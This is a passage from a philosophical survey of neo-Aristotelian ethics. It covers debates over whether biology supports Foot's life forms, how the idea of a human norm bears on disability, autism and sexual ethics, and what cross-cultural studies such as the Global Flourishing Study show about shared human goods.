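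Micah Lott and John Hacker-Wright reply that the research is irrelevant to what is good in a human life. According to Moosavi, Lott argues that wolves pursue their ends by instinct and humans by practical reason. Understanding human life therefore requires understanding which actions have a good justification, which people with practical wisdom know and no experiment can measure. If they judge that cruelty is unjustified, a discovery that cruelty once helped people leave descendants would not show that they are wrong.

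This answers Millgram, but Moosavi thinks that it creates another problem. Foot's followers call themselves naturalists, and standards of good reasoning are not obviously any more natural than moral ones. She suggests that they should argue as follows:

1. Standards of goodness for plants and animals are natural.
2. If those standards are natural, then so are the standards of goodness for human life.
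3. Moral standards are standards of goodness for human life.
4. So moral standards are natural.

It is hard to find one sense of "goodness" that makes all the premises true. If a good trait is one that helps to spread an organism's genes, such standards clearly exist in nature, but they don't resemble human morality. The resemblance is closer if "good" means helping an organism to flourish, but critics doubt that biologists need to assume that organisms such as oaks flourish, and the argument about human morality came to depend on whether they do.

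### Does biology presuppose life forms?

William FitzPatrick argued in 2000 that genes, not flourishing, explain what traits are for. Male elephant seals fight over females and sometimes die of their wounds. FitzPatrick held that the fighting has a function because it spreads the seals' genes, though it harms their welfare. Moosavi notes that Foot could describe the fights as part of a characteristic elephant seal life. But the deeper challenge is that if organisms are only vehicles for genes, as Richard Dawkins described them, talk of flourishing may be a habit of speech that science has made obsolete.

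Foot's defenders answer that biologists need the concept of a life form. They rely on Thompson's argument in *The Representation of Life* that nobody can recognise eating or reproduction in an organism without some idea of how its kind lives. There he also takes up Hegel's decision to include life among the categories of logic.

Lockhart and Lott (2024), in *Are life forms real?*, explain why it is hard to avoid Thompson's conclusion by defining life in more basic terms. If living things are those that grow and develop, then a heap of rubbish seems to qualify and a seedling that dies on its first day does not. Excluding the heap because it doesn't grow in the relevant way makes the definition circular, since the relevant way is the way that living things grow.

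Hacker-Wright in 2009 and Lott in 2012 applied this argument to evolutionary biology. Evolutionary biologists explain how living things came to be as they are, so they must be able to recognise living things. Lott added that biologists' concepts, such as gene and reproduction, make sense only against the background of a life form. If so, biologists rely on judgments about life forms in order to have anything to research, and those judgments are not findings of evolutionary biology that later research might overturn.

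Moosavi objects that scientists often abandon the ideas with which they began. Organic chemistry started as the study of compounds from plants and animals, which people thought contained a special vital force. Chemists then found that they could obtain the same compounds from non-living sources, and they redefined organic compounds as those containing a significant amount of carbon. Similarly, most people untrained in physics think a moving object needs something to keep it moving, but Newton showed that it does not. Biologists could likewise abandon the concept of a life form. Many twentieth-century biologists defined evolution as a change in the frequencies of genes in a population, without mentioning organisms. If they can also define a gene by its chemistry and its ability to replicate, they may not need life forms there either. Moosavi doesn't claim that they succeed, but she argues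 that philosophers have to look at the science to find out.

### Odenbaugh's choice between selection and vitalism

Jay Odenbaugh argued in 2017 that biology offers only one good account of how a trait can malfunction, the selected effects theory. On this theory, the heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping blood. A heart that can't pump is malfunctioning because it fails to do what earlier hearts were selected for doing.

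If Foot's followers adopt this theory, they face Millgram's problem again. As Lockhart and Lott summarise Odenbaugh's argument, xenophobia and sexual violence could turn out to have functions in human life. Odenbaugh thinks appealing to cultural evolution would not help, because customs can spread by helping one group to eliminate another. If Foot's followers reject the theory, he accuses them of vitalism, the discredited belief that living things contain a special force.

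The charge of vitalism against Lockhart and Lott is unfair. Vitalists think that a life force moves matter in ways that chemistry can't explain. Lockhart and Lott think that chemistry can explain every movement of the molecules, but that telling whether an organism is defending itself or defecating also requires knowing how it lives.

As an alternative to the selected effects theory, Lockhart and Lott point to "organisational" theories, which explain a part's function by what it contributes to a system that keeps itself going. For example, the heart pumps blood, which feeds the tissues, including the heart itself. These theories are close to Foot's idea of playing a part in a life. Moosavi is also hopeful about recent work on development, in which biologists treat whole organisms as more than the products of their genes, but she warns that this work could support some other theory of organisms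 instead of Thompson's.

Lockhart and Lott also look at some of the biology, as Moosavi asked. They examine a 2023 paper in *Cell* on the protein mesh that supports the membrane of red blood cells in pigs. The paper describes what the parts of the mesh do, such as acting as a hub for fibres. If a disease deformed the mesh in 99 per cent of pigs, the researchers would have no reason to retract the paper, because they were not reporting what most pigs are like. Similarly, a book on monarch butterflies states that all monarchs pass through five larval stages, and also that more than 90 per cent of them die as eggs or larvae. Its writers saw no contradiction, because they were describing a monarch's complete development.

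These examples show that working biologists do make the judgments Thompson described and that it is wrong to dismiss them as folklore, but not that Odenbaugh is mistaken about what makes them true. People knew a great deal about water before they knew that it was H2O. Similarly, William Harvey discovered in the seventeenth century that the heart pumps blood, long before anyone knew about natural selection, but the heart's evolutionary history might still be what gives it its function. Lockhart and Lott accept this and say that they are not trying to refute the other theories. Because their examples come from cell biology and natural history, they also leave open Moosavi's question about genes in evolutionary theory.

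### What makes one description correct?

In *Species Natures*, Lewens (2020) grants for the sake of argument that people can't think about living things without thinking of life forms, but asks what makes one description of a life form true and a rival description false. Foot and Thompson say that neither statistics nor evolutionary history settles it. Suppose one naturalist claims that humans live to 110 and another that they live to 60. Hardly anyone reaches 110, but the first naturalist can reply that everyone who dies sooner is defective, just as breeding is characteristic of mayflies even though most die too early to breed. Lewens also imagines two naturalists who disagree about whether chimpanzees characteristically kill newborns. Each can dismiss awkward cases as malfunctions and fit the remaining evidence into a coherent account.

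Lockhart and Lott reply that such disputes take place against an undisputed background. The claim that humans live to the age of four would clearly be false even if a disaster made four the average lifespan, since four-year-olds are not fully grown. Some correct descriptions also allow a range. Sea otters have between 600,000 and a million hairs per square inch, which keep them warm in place of blubber. An otter with 900,000 has nothing wrong with it, but one with 100,000 would presumably freeze. Similarly, there need not be an exact age to which humans live.

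The reply to the chimpanzee example draws on field research. In 1999 two primatologists reviewed the known killings of infants and found them too varied to explain. The killers were male or female, acted alone or in groups, and did not always eat the victim. By 2020 Lowe and colleagues had 24 years of records from the Budongo Forest in Uganda, where chimpanzees often killed infants, and used them to compare four explanations. If the killers wanted meat, they should have eaten the whole body. A nursing mother does not ovulate, so males might instead have killed infants to mate with the mother sooner. In that case they should have spared their own offspring and left the mother uninjured. The records gave most support to an explanation of this second kind. More observation can therefore help settle a question that once looked impossible to answer.

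This is a good answer to Lewens about chimpanzees, but it raises a problem that Lockhart and Lott don't discuss. They are willing to write, as a rough first version, that male chimpanzees commit infanticide so that they can reproduce more quickly. If some refined version of this belongs in the description of the life form, then Foot's inference to defect implies that a male who never harms infants may be defective. Few people will mind this conclusion about chimpanzees, who can't be wicked. But if researchers found a similar pattern in human violence, no follower of Foot would accept that gentle men were defective. Foot's defenders therefore need a reason not to apply the method to humans, especially if it works well for other animals.

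### Are life forms only useful fictions?

Lewens himself proposes that life forms are indispensable to biologists but not real. He imagines an embryologist faced with an unmanageable variety of embryos, many of which die early or develop in odd ways. To organise her research, she picks certain outcomes and treats them as the proper ends of development. On this view, nature contains only individual organisms, and she projects the life form onto them. Lewens also draws on psychological research into "folk essentialism", people's tendency to think that members of a species share a hidden essence. If people have this tendency whether or not life forms exist, the fact that life forms seem obvious is weak evidence that they do.

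Lockhart and Lott find a flaw in the story about the embryologist. She starts with sperm, eggs and embryos, but Lewens has already granted that nobody can recognise such things without some idea of a life form, so she can't begin with organisms and add the life forms later. Lewens could avoid this objection by claiming that organisms are projections too, and that people impose the division between living and non-living things on the world. Lockhart and Lott admit that nothing in Foot or Thompson rules this out. They think, surely rightly, that anyone who doubts the difference between a plant and a rock has a lot to explain.

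Even so, the reality of plants does not by itself show that breaking promises is wrong. Someone can agree that humans really are alive and have a life form, but disagree with Foot about almost everything that belongs in it. Lockhart and Lott say they have not shown that her approach to ethics is convincing.

### The price of independence from biology

Most defenders of Foot think that people know part of the human life form without observing it, through practical reason or through being virtuous. This protects their moral views from unwelcome discoveries. Thompson worried that ethics would otherwise become a branch of biology, and he was right that nobody should wait for a study of chimpanzees before condemning infanticide. But if no discovery about human behaviour could count against the claim that humans need justice, then no such discovery could support it either.

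In 2015 Woodcock argued that this leaves the content of the theory indeterminate. Suppose one person, after careful reflection, thinks that a good human life centres on loyalty to family, even at the expense of strangers, and another thinks that it requires equal concern for everyone. Both claim to know this from the inside, as human beings who reason about how to live. Defenders of the theory can't settle the disagreement by observing what humans do, because they hold that this kind of knowledge doesn't come from observation. They also can't appeal to what a virtuous person would say, because the two people disagree about who is virtuous. Lockhart and Lott set Woodcock's objection aside because they are writing about life forms in general, but they acknowledge that Foot's defenders still have to answer it.

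Land (2019), in *Function and Goodness in the Work of Philippa Foot*, reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion by a different argument. A deer that escapes predators by camouflage survives, but not in the way that deer characteristically survive, so Foot would regard its colouring as a lucky accident, not a natural excellence. An observer must therefore be able to tell a function from a helpful accident. This is harder with humans, because a helpful accident can be widespread and because human ends go beyond survival and reproduction. Nobody can say which traits contribute to those ends without knowing what the ends are. Land doubts that observation could provide the knowledge of human life that Foot's theory needs.

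Philosophers also disagree about whether a theory so independent of biology still counts as naturalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lott has argued that Foot's view is at least compatible with the existence of non-natural moral facts. Moosavi thinks this misses what is distinctive about Foot, for whom good reasoning is a matter of being a good living thing of a certain kind. Whether the theory counts as naturalism matters less for the human-nature reading than whether it can yield definite content without relying on what people already think.

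On some questions, observation and reflection agree. Babies die if nobody looks after them, and adults who can't sleep soon fall ill. Both observation and reflection support the claim that food, rest and care are good for humans, so it matters little which comes first here. Woodcock's objection is most serious where the two disagree, as in the treatment of outsiders. A description of how humans have usually lived includes a great deal of prejudice, and Foot's defenders reject that prejudice because they already think it unjust.

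## Disability, sexuality and changing natures: who sets the human norm

Nearly everyone needs food, rest and care, so a standard for human lives based only on those needs would exclude few people. Standards for hearing, conversation or sex exclude many more, including people who say their lives are good. To judge how a theory of human nature treats these people, we have to distinguish three claims: that a person is simply unusual; that they have a natural defect, meaning that some part or activity of theirs falls short of the human life form; and that their life goes worse, or matters less, than other lives.

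### What Foot's theory implies about a deaf man

Foot recognises bodily defects in humans, though she does not infer that a trait is a defect just because it is unusual, as her example of the blue tit without its blue patch showed. In *Three Aristotelian Accounts of Disease and Disability*, Glackin quotes her as including hearing among the things that natural standards cover. Humans hear, and hearing plays a part in human life because it warns people of danger and lets them learn speech. By Foot's usual inference, a deaf man has a natural defect.

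For Foot, a disability implies nothing about a person's character, because a vice is a defect of will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even if an untreatable psychological condition stops someone from enjoying helping others, Foot does not count this against his charity. She thinks he needs more virtue than other people do to act well.

Her theory also doesn't imply that a deaf man's life matters less. In her essay on euthanasia, she held that people keep their right not to be killed even when death would be better for them, so this right doesn't depend on how well a life is going. The basic goods she listed there, such as hope and the support of a family or community, don't include hearing or walking.

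It is harder to say whether the theory implies that the deaf man's life goes worse. Foot's example of the oak in a sheltered valley suggests that a defect need not be bad for whoever has it. But on Lott's account of benefit, if hearing belongs to the characteristic human life, the deaf man lacks something good even if he never feels the lack.

### Ears and languages

Many Deaf people (the capital letter marks membership of a signing community) reject this conclusion. Glackin describes communities with their own languages, literatures and politics, whose members see themselves as a linguistic minority, no more deficient as humans than French-speaking Quebecers are as Canadians. Many of them oppose cochlear implants for deaf babies because they think implants remove the children from their culture.

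Glackin does not claim that they are right about deafness, only that biology gives no reason to judge them by the standards of the species. A Deaf woman belongs to many groups, and each has its typical ways of living. Foot tried to answer the sceptic who doesn't care about being a good human being. Glackin thinks she should have worried more about someone who wants to be a different sort of human being. He borrows an example from China Miéville's novel *The Scar*. A city punishes a convict, Tanner Sack, by grafting tentacles onto his chest. Pirates free him and give him a job under water, where the tentacles are useful, and he later pays for gills. Tanner has no reason to care that humans typically lack tentacles and gills.

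Foot could reply that Deaf people live a recognisably human life and that signing meets a human need, so "humans share a language" may describe the life form better than "humans hear". By that standard a fluent signer lacks nothing, but a deaf child whose family doesn't sign may start school without a full language, which is a serious harm. The human-nature reading can therefore identify some harms without condemning anyone for being unusual.

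But the reply depends on choosing the right level of description. A wheelchair user fits "humans get about" but not "humans walk", and if the description were general enough, nobody would have a defect. Asking what a capacity does for people narrows the choice, but the answer varies with their surroundings. Glackin quotes Ray Aldred, a philosopher with muscular dystrophy, about a trip to Las Vegas. His friends walked between distant buildings in scorching heat and arrived exhausted, while he turned up the speed of his wheelchair.

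### Disability as difference

Elizabeth Barnes (2016), in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, defends the "mere-difference" view, on which disability makes people different but does not by itself make them worse off. She compares being disabled with being gay or male, according to a review of *The Minority Body*, her book on physical disability, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She does not deny that disabled people suffer harm, and points out that disability is associated with poverty, unemployment and isolation in present societies.

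Barnes gives a lot of weight to what disabled people say about their own lives. Majorities have often dismissed what marginalised groups said about their own well-being, as Barnes illustrates with the treatment of gay people in the 1950s. The majorities were often wrong, and did great harm. There is also evidence that non-disabled people are bad at predicting how satisfied disabled people are. Barnes accepts that disabled people can be mistaken, but she thinks anyone who contradicts them needs a better reason than a feeling that disability must be bad.

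Nussbaum and Sen would warn that people adapt their expectations to their circumstances. Glackin repeats their example of Kerala, which had the highest life expectancy in India but whose inhabitants complained of ill health far more often than people in desperately poor Bihar. Barnes replies that dismissing a disabled person's contentment as adaptation already assumes that the disability is bad, and that the same argument could be used to discredit the contentment of gay people. Her reply is strong where testimony is the only evidence, but Kerala's reports of ill health could also be checked against its death rate. For deafness, the nearest equivalent check is whether Deaf people have friends, knowledge and worthwhile work.

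The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) suggests that philosophers disagree less than they appear to about whether disability is bad by itself. If "by itself" means "whatever else is true", hardly anything is bad by itself, since even the value of sight depends on there being something worth seeing. *What is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* interprets the opposing "bad-difference" view as the claim that a person is likely to be worse off, all things considered, with a disability than without it. Both views could be true, because a disability that is not bad by itself could still leave most people who have it slightly worse off.

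Several philosophers have argued that disabled people can reach the goods of life in other ways. Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman observe that goods such as knowledge, achievement and friendship come in many forms, and that most people have more opportunities for them than they can use. A blind woman can listen to symphonies and a deaf man can look at paintings, and each may have as much beauty in their life as someone who can do both. The argument suits neo-Aristotelians because the goods they list are already general. Finnis lists aesthetic experience rather than music, and Nussbaum says her account leaves room for diverse ways of flourishing.

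It has limits, however. Someone with fewer routes to a good may need more luck or effort to reach it, and has fewer alternatives if one closes. Jeff McMahan argues that if each disability were harmless, a person who had all of them would be no worse off than anyone else, which is unbelievable. The encyclopedia suggests in reply that losing one route may do no harm while others remain, but losing the last one does great harm. So whether a defect harms someone depends on what else that person can do and on their surroundings.

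Steven Alvarez concludes that Foot should give up general statements about the human life form, because they imply that flourishing requires physical capacities that some people do well without. This goes too far, because without some general statements about what humans need, nobody could say which goods a deaf child must be able to reach.

Glackin makes a similar complaint about Nussbaum, whose single list of capabilities seems to make some disabled people inferior examples of the human type. Nussbaum replies that a separate, lower list would give governments an excuse not to spend money on disabled people. Glackin would prefer doctors, disabled people and the wider society to negotiate the standards. The proposal is humane, but it makes the norm depend on what people can agree to, and disabled people have often been the weakest party in such negotiations.

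### Dependence as part of the life form

In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), Alasdair MacIntyre complained that moral philosophers wrote as though healthy adults were the normal case and the sick and disabled were other people, whom the healthy might treat kindly. But all humans are helpless as infants, nearly all are sometimes ill or injured, and many need daily care in old age. In Foot's terms, "humans depend on one another's care" describes the human life form, just as "wolves hunt in packs" describes that of wolves.

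People therefore need virtues for receiving care as well as for giving it, and a man too proud to accept help lacks one of them. Parents also shouldn't make their care depend on how clever or attractive a child turns out to be, because children learn to reason for themselves only if somebody looks after them before anyone knows how they will turn out.

This improves on Aristotle's account of a man whose brain injury prevents him from deliberating about his life. MacIntyre still thinks becoming an independent reasoner is central to flourishing, so he would say the man has lost something important. But needing constant care does not put him outside the characteristic human life, and it gives nobody a reason to think they owe him less.

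### Autism and the disputed norm

People disagree about the norm itself when they disagree about autism, whereas those who disagree about deafness at least agree about what ears do. Chapman (2021), in *Neurodiversity and the Social Ecology of Mental Functions*, explains that psychiatrists typically identify a mental dysfunction by comparing the individual with a broader functional norm, using models meant to fit physiology or evolutionary biology. The neurodiversity movement instead regards conditions such as autism, dyspraxia and bipolar disorder as part of humanity's natural variation.

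An autistic engineer who says exactly what she means and misses most hints falls short of the human norm if humans characteristically communicate with tact and suggestion. But if they characteristically tell one another what they think, some of her colleagues fall short. Both ways of communicating help people live together, and we cannot learn which one sets the standard by studying anatomy or counting conversations.

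Calling a condition natural does not settle the matter in her favour, since measles is natural too. In *Does the heterogeneity of autism undermine the neurodiversity paradigm?*, Hughes says the movement's most central claim is that autism is not a disorder, which it supports by arguing that autism is not intrinsically harmful. Some autistic people run companies, while others never speak and need help all their lives. As his title suggests, this variation makes any such general claim hard to defend. It is equally a problem for anyone who calls autism as such a defect.

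Chapman and Carel (2022), in *Neurodiversity, epistemic injustice, and the good human life*, argue that common ideas of the good life leave out autistic forms of happiness. The result is a trap in which other people can recognise someone as autistic or as thriving, but not as both. If a thriving person can't really be autistic, no autistic life can ever count as evidence against the norm. (Aristotle could explain away wise slaves in much the same way.)

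Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, quotes their proposal that people should judge someone's courage or kindness by that person's own capacities rather than by a species norm. Aristotle partly adjusted the standard to the individual too, when he said that the right amount of food for the wrestler Milo would be too much for a beginner. But individual capacities can't be the whole standard. An autistic man may show kindness by repairing a friend's computer without saying anything comforting. This is kind because it helps the friend, and people can recognize that only if they know what is good for friends.

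### Arguments from the purpose of sex

In the *Summa contra Gentiles*, Aquinas argued that the natural purpose of semen is procreation, so deliberately emitting it in a way that can't lead to conception is contrary to nature. *Natural law, Aquinas and the Magisterium* (2014), by a Catholic critic of the argument, points out that he ranked this as a worse sexual offence than rape. The argument applies to masturbation and contraception as well as sex between men.

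Aquinas anticipated the objection that people may walk on their hands without doing much wrong. He replied that this hardly affects the human good, whereas wasting semen works against the survival of the species. The 2014 article finds this reply inadequate. The purpose of semen implies only that such acts are silly if one is trying to conceive. A species is also not a living thing, so it can't itself benefit from surviving. Families and societies do benefit from having children, but they don't need every sexual act to produce one. Nor do they need everyone to have children, and Aquinas can hardly have thought otherwise, since he was a celibate friar.

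Grisez and Finnis need a different argument because they refuse to deduce duties from natural functions. For Grisez, procreation is a good that people need not pursue but must never act directly against. A married couple may therefore have intercourse on infertile days but may not use contraceptives. He says the obligation grows as intercourse approaches the point where conception might follow. The article compares this to the net that drops onto Ares and Aphrodite in bed in the *Odyssey*. It also rejects his claim that contraception injures the unconceived child, because no such child exists.

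This argument does not apply to sex between two men, because they are not preventing conception. In "Law, Morality, and 'Sexual Orientation'" (1994), Finnis argued instead from the good of marriage, which he thinks combines friendship with parenthood. In his view, a husband and wife who have intercourse unite biologically in an act of the reproductive kind, and so experience their marriage as a real union. Two men cannot unite in this way, so he concludes that their sexual acts give them only the illusion of sharing such a good.

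Infertile married couples are a problem for this view. Finnis holds that their intercourse is still of the reproductive kind, much as Thompson's sparrow had wings although it never flew. But a wing that can't fly is defective, whereas Finnis regards the infertile couple's act as fully marital. He can reply that any defect is in their bodies, not in the act. Even then, the act is good although it can't produce a child. An obvious explanation is that it expresses and strengthens their life together, and two men or two women could give the same explanation for sex between them.

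Some Catholic writers have developed that explanation. Aquinas himself called the friendship between husband and wife the greatest friendship, because they share their whole domestic life as well as sex, although he used this to defend lifelong marriage. In *The Sexual Person* (2008), the theologians Todd Salzman and Michael Lawler argued that sexual acts are good when they belong to a just and loving relationship that suits the people in it. For gay people, this means a relationship with someone of the same sex. Defenders of the traditional rule answer that close friendship does not need sex. That is true for some people, but for many others the rule forbids the main way to have a kind of companionship that both sides of the debate regard as a great good.

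These writers agree about the biology. They disagree about whether the relevant purpose is that of an organ, an act or a shared life, and biological facts can't resolve that disagreement. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus even appealed to nature to defend incest, according to the 2014 article, on the ground that animals have no trouble with it. Showing that something is a natural defect would not settle the moral question either. Glackin notes that the World Health Organization classified homosexuality as a disease until 1990. Christopher Boorse, a philosopher of medicine, went on calling it one but insisted that he meant no ethical judgement.

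### The killer who resigns from the species

Such disputes are about what belongs in the human life form. In *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, Woodcock (2018) asks how Foot's followers can say who is subject to that form. He uses three cases to build what he calls the membership objection.

He begins with mutants, such as the first meerkats to warn others of predators, which were behaving oddly for their kind. Likewise, some early human must have been unusually sympathetic. It seems wrong to call these individuals defective when the same trait is a natural excellence in their descendants. Foot could say that each trait was a defect until it became characteristic, but then every improvement would begin as a defect. A better reply for her followers is to repeat that observation alone doesn't determine a life form, and to add that people can revise their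 idea of how a creature lives. For example, an emu with small wings looks defective until people think of emus as flightless.

Foot's theory also seems to offer no guidance to intelligent aliens. Her followers could claim that the same standards bind every rational being, but this was Immanuel Kant's view, and it would make the appeal to human nature unnecessary. They would be more consistent if they kept Foot's view that each rational species has its own standards, and added that species with similar ways of life will probably have similar standards.

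The last case is Francis Dolarhyde, the murderer in Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon* (1981), who believes that he is turning into a being greater than a man and that his victims matter no more than slugs. Foot's followers can't give the obvious reply, that his genes and anatomy show he is a deluded human being, because they denied that biological facts are decisive in order to deal with the mutants. They also can't say that murder is irrational for any being that reasons, because they gave up that claim when they dealt with the aliens. If people help to write the description of a life form, and each form has its own standards, Dolarhyde can apparently write his own description and so set his own standards.

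Woodcock presents the result as a trilemma:

- If observable biological facts define the human life form, valuable mutants count as defective.
- If rational agency is what matters, the theory turns into Kant's.
- If people's own interpretation defines the life form, a killer can interpret himself out of it.

Woodcock expects Foot's followers to object that their view never allowed people to invent life forms. Groll and Lott, for example, insist that learning about a life form takes fieldwork. Woodcock answers that each of their replies is plausible alone but makes another objection worse. Foot's followers could also accept that morality binds only those who identify as human. Foot would surely have refused, since she wanted to be able to tell a Nazi that he was wrong.

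A better reply is to separate who is human from what is good for humans. Descent can settle who is human, as Hull held. Dolarhyde had human parents, and so did the first unusually sympathetic person, whatever either of them believed. Sympathy wasn't a defect just because it was unusual. An unusual trait is a defect only if it gets in the way of living well, and we can't judge that from biology alone. A lone murderer also can't redefine his kind, just as one speaker can't change what a French word means.

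The reply deals with Dolarhyde, but it doesn't answer Crane and Sandler's objection that moral standards would apply to Martians too. It would be strange if the wrongness of murder depended on the murderer's ancestry. Tanner Sack is harmless and Dolarhyde monstrous because of how they treat other people, though both depart from the human pattern.

### Can the life form change and stay objective?

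If the human life form is like the meaning of a word, which a whole community can change but one speaker can't, then standards for human lives may have a history. Matthew Congdon (2023) argues in *Changing Our Nature* that such standards could still be objective, though many philosophers think a history would make them less so. He points out that Foot already allowed life forms to change, and that what an oak needs is not a matter of opinion even though oaks evolved. He counts a standard as objective if it constrains people in ways they did not choose, which it can do without being eternal.

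He also thinks that humans change their own life form by finding words for it, an idea he takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. When scientists introduced the term "microbiome", the bacteria in people's intestines did not change, but putting a feeling into words can change the feeling. A woman who realises that her affection for a friend contains jealousy has discovered something, and she could have got it wrong, but seeing her affection this way may also change it. Taylor calls this articulation, as opposed to description.

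Congdon extends this to the life form by arguing that goods such as friendship, and harms such as humiliation, depend on people's capacity for certain emotions and evaluations, and that those emotions and evaluations depend partly on the concepts people have. On this argument, a large movement that changes the concepts can change what flourishing consists in.

Congdon's main example is the struggle against the oppression of women, which produced terms such as "sexual harassment" and "marital rape". The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams thinks the moral concepts needed to condemn this oppression always existed and people failed to apply them. Robert Pippin finds it implausible that a moral fact lay hidden for thousands of years. Congdon thinks both assume that objective moral facts would have to be timeless. In his view, the harm was real before anyone had the new words, because the oppression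 deprived women of things they needed. But the movement also created new forms of work, love and family life, and so added to the ways people can flourish.

He treats differences between cultures similarly. People from different societies can appeal to needs they share, and together they may find new words for those needs. The result binds everyone who shares the life form, though not every rational being.

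Objectivity survives in Congdon's sense, since a harasser can't make his conduct harmless by disliking the word "harassment". But not every change of concepts is an improvement. Suppose a society develops a rich vocabulary of female honour, and women come to feel real pride in never leaving the house. This might be a new way of flourishing or a more effective form of confinement. Congdon says that articulations can be mistaken and must remain faithful to what people need, but he also holds that there is no fixed standard and that people revise their standards as they use them. This hardly matters for needs that articulation doesn't change, such as sleep or an infant's need for care, but it matters for honour, love and work, because the people who judge the change will already think in the new terms.

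The human-nature reading was supposed to supply values that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If Congdon is right, it can fully do this only for needs that stay the same however people describe them. The rest of the standard depends partly on how people have come to understand themselves, and therefore on whose descriptions others adopt. "Deaf" with a capital letter and "neurodiversity" are recent examples, and the people they describe had to argue for both terms.

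## What cross-cultural research shows about shared human goods

People need sleep and infants need care, however anyone describes these needs. Researchers can look for other goods like these by comparing societies that differ in wealth, religion and customs. But they may be studying either what people approve of or what makes people's lives go better, and the two can differ. Sailors who ate no fresh food for months got scurvy whether or not they valued fresh food. For centuries, many Chinese families approved of binding their daughters' feet, even though it crippled the girls.

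Only evidence of benefit bears directly on whether human nature makes something good for people, because approval is an attitude. Universal approval of a practice would still be a useful clue, because people who have lived with it for generations have had time to notice whether it hurts them, although those it hurts may have had little say. The best evidence that something is good for humans as such would be that people in very different societies, including some that don't prize it, do better with it than without it.

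### Seven kinds of cooperation

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality consists of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. It used game theory to derive seven kinds of behaviour that people everywhere should regard as good: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting what others already possess. It derived bravery and deference from models of conflict like the hawk-dove game, and predicted that people would praise both because a show of strength met by a retreat settles a dispute with less harm than a fight.

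The study used a random sample of 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. The sample covers six regions and includes the Maasai, the Copper Inuit and Highland Scots. For each society, the archive has at least 1,200 pages and the work of a trained ethnographer who lived there for more than a year. Two researchers read 3,460 paragraphs, mostly about ethics and norms, and recorded any sign that people considered one of the seven behaviours good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, independently coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three then resolved all their disagreements through discussion. Before the discussion, they had agreed moderately well overall but poorly about fairness, because the third coder had also counted ordinary sharing.

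Of the 962 moral judgments they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where one ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. Respect for property turned up in 54 of the 60 societies and helping relatives in 47, but dividing disputed resources in only 9. A society may have held values that its records don't mention, since the researchers tended to find more of the seven values in societies on which the archive had more material.

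The 961 favourable judgments are weaker evidence than they seem. Coders could count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and ethnographers who write about a people's ethics are more likely to describe its rules than the matters it is indifferent to. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in supernatural punishment across 15 cultures, adds that research on coded ethnographies has systematic gaps, unrepresentative samples and outdated categories. Still, if a society had generally despised courage or thought it wrong to help one's relatives, an ethnographer would probably have noticed.

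Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to extend the search to 256 societies. They counted words linked to each value, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for heroism, in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. Most of the values appeared in most societies, with only small differences between regions. But when they used the word counts to predict the earlier hand coding, the counts flagged far too many paragraphs. Human readers had found family values in 138 of the paragraphs, while the word counts flagged 579, 469 of them wrongly. The method also gives a paragraph the same score whether people think helping one's family is right or wrong. So the study suggests that societies outside the original 60 discuss similar matters, but it adds little evidence that they approve of the same things.

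### Who counts as a member of the group

In Curry and colleagues' coding scheme, respecting property includes not stealing, "from your group at least". Avenging a relative's death counts as helping one's family, and siding with one's group in a dispute counts as helping the group. A society that raided its neighbours and divided the loot fairly could therefore display all seven virtues. The researchers also noted that societies differed in who could own property and in what they could own, which sometimes included other people.

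Hostility to outsiders may be as widespread as cooperation. Alfano and colleagues quote a report that the Bedouin take pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, but also one that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and admire healers instead. An earlier survey that Curry and colleagues cite found that 90 of 168 societies considered vengeance by a kin group legitimate. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) found that people tended to condemn wrongs less severely if they happened far away or long ago. Anyone who infers that cooperation is good for humans because nearly every society approves of it would need a reason not to infer the same about favouring one's own side.

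The journal published the 2019 study with comments from other researchers, some of whom argued that people can approve of rules that harm them. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban gave the example of India's ban on killing cows, which they blamed for overgrazing and starvation. Curry and colleagues replied that the ban might serve cooperation in some less obvious way, but accepted that moral rules are often far from ideal and sometimes destructive. The philosopher David Wong objected that a worthwhile life involves more than cooperation, including beauty and the freedom to pursue one's own aims, and Curry and colleagues agreed. They were explaining what people call moral, which may well belong to human nature in Machery's sense, and did not claim that it is what makes a life go well.

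### Flourishing in 22 countries

The Global Flourishing Study comes closer to measuring benefit. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports its first results, from 202,898 people in 22 countries and territories on six continents. The polling company Gallup drew samples meant to represent each country's adults, and the researchers plan to question the same people every year for five years. The main index averages the answers to twelve questions, each scored from 0 to 10, with two questions each about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security.

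National averages ranged from 5.89 in Japan to 8.10 in Indonesia. The researchers warn against treating these figures as a ranking, because people may understand the questions and the scale differently in different languages. Comparisons between people in the same country are safer, and some showed differences in the same direction in nearly every country. Adults who recalled being abused in childhood scored lower in every country except Israel, where the survey didn't ask about abuse. The average difference was about a third of a point after allowing for other childhood circumstances. People who had felt like outsiders while growing up also scored lower, and people who had been in excellent health as children scored higher.

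Other differences varied greatly in size. In this table, a positive figure means that the first group scored higher.

| Groups compared | Largest difference | Smallest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Employed and unemployed | 1.50 (United States) | 0.09 (Kenya) |
| Married and divorced | 0.92 (Israel) | 0.10 (Argentina) |
| At religious services more than weekly and never | 2.33 (Hong Kong) | 0.15 (India) |
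| Good and bad relationship with mother in childhood | 0.63 (Indonesia) | −0.14 (Israel) |
| Childhood family that got by and one in great financial difficulty | 0.92 (Turkey) | 0.00 (Sweden) |

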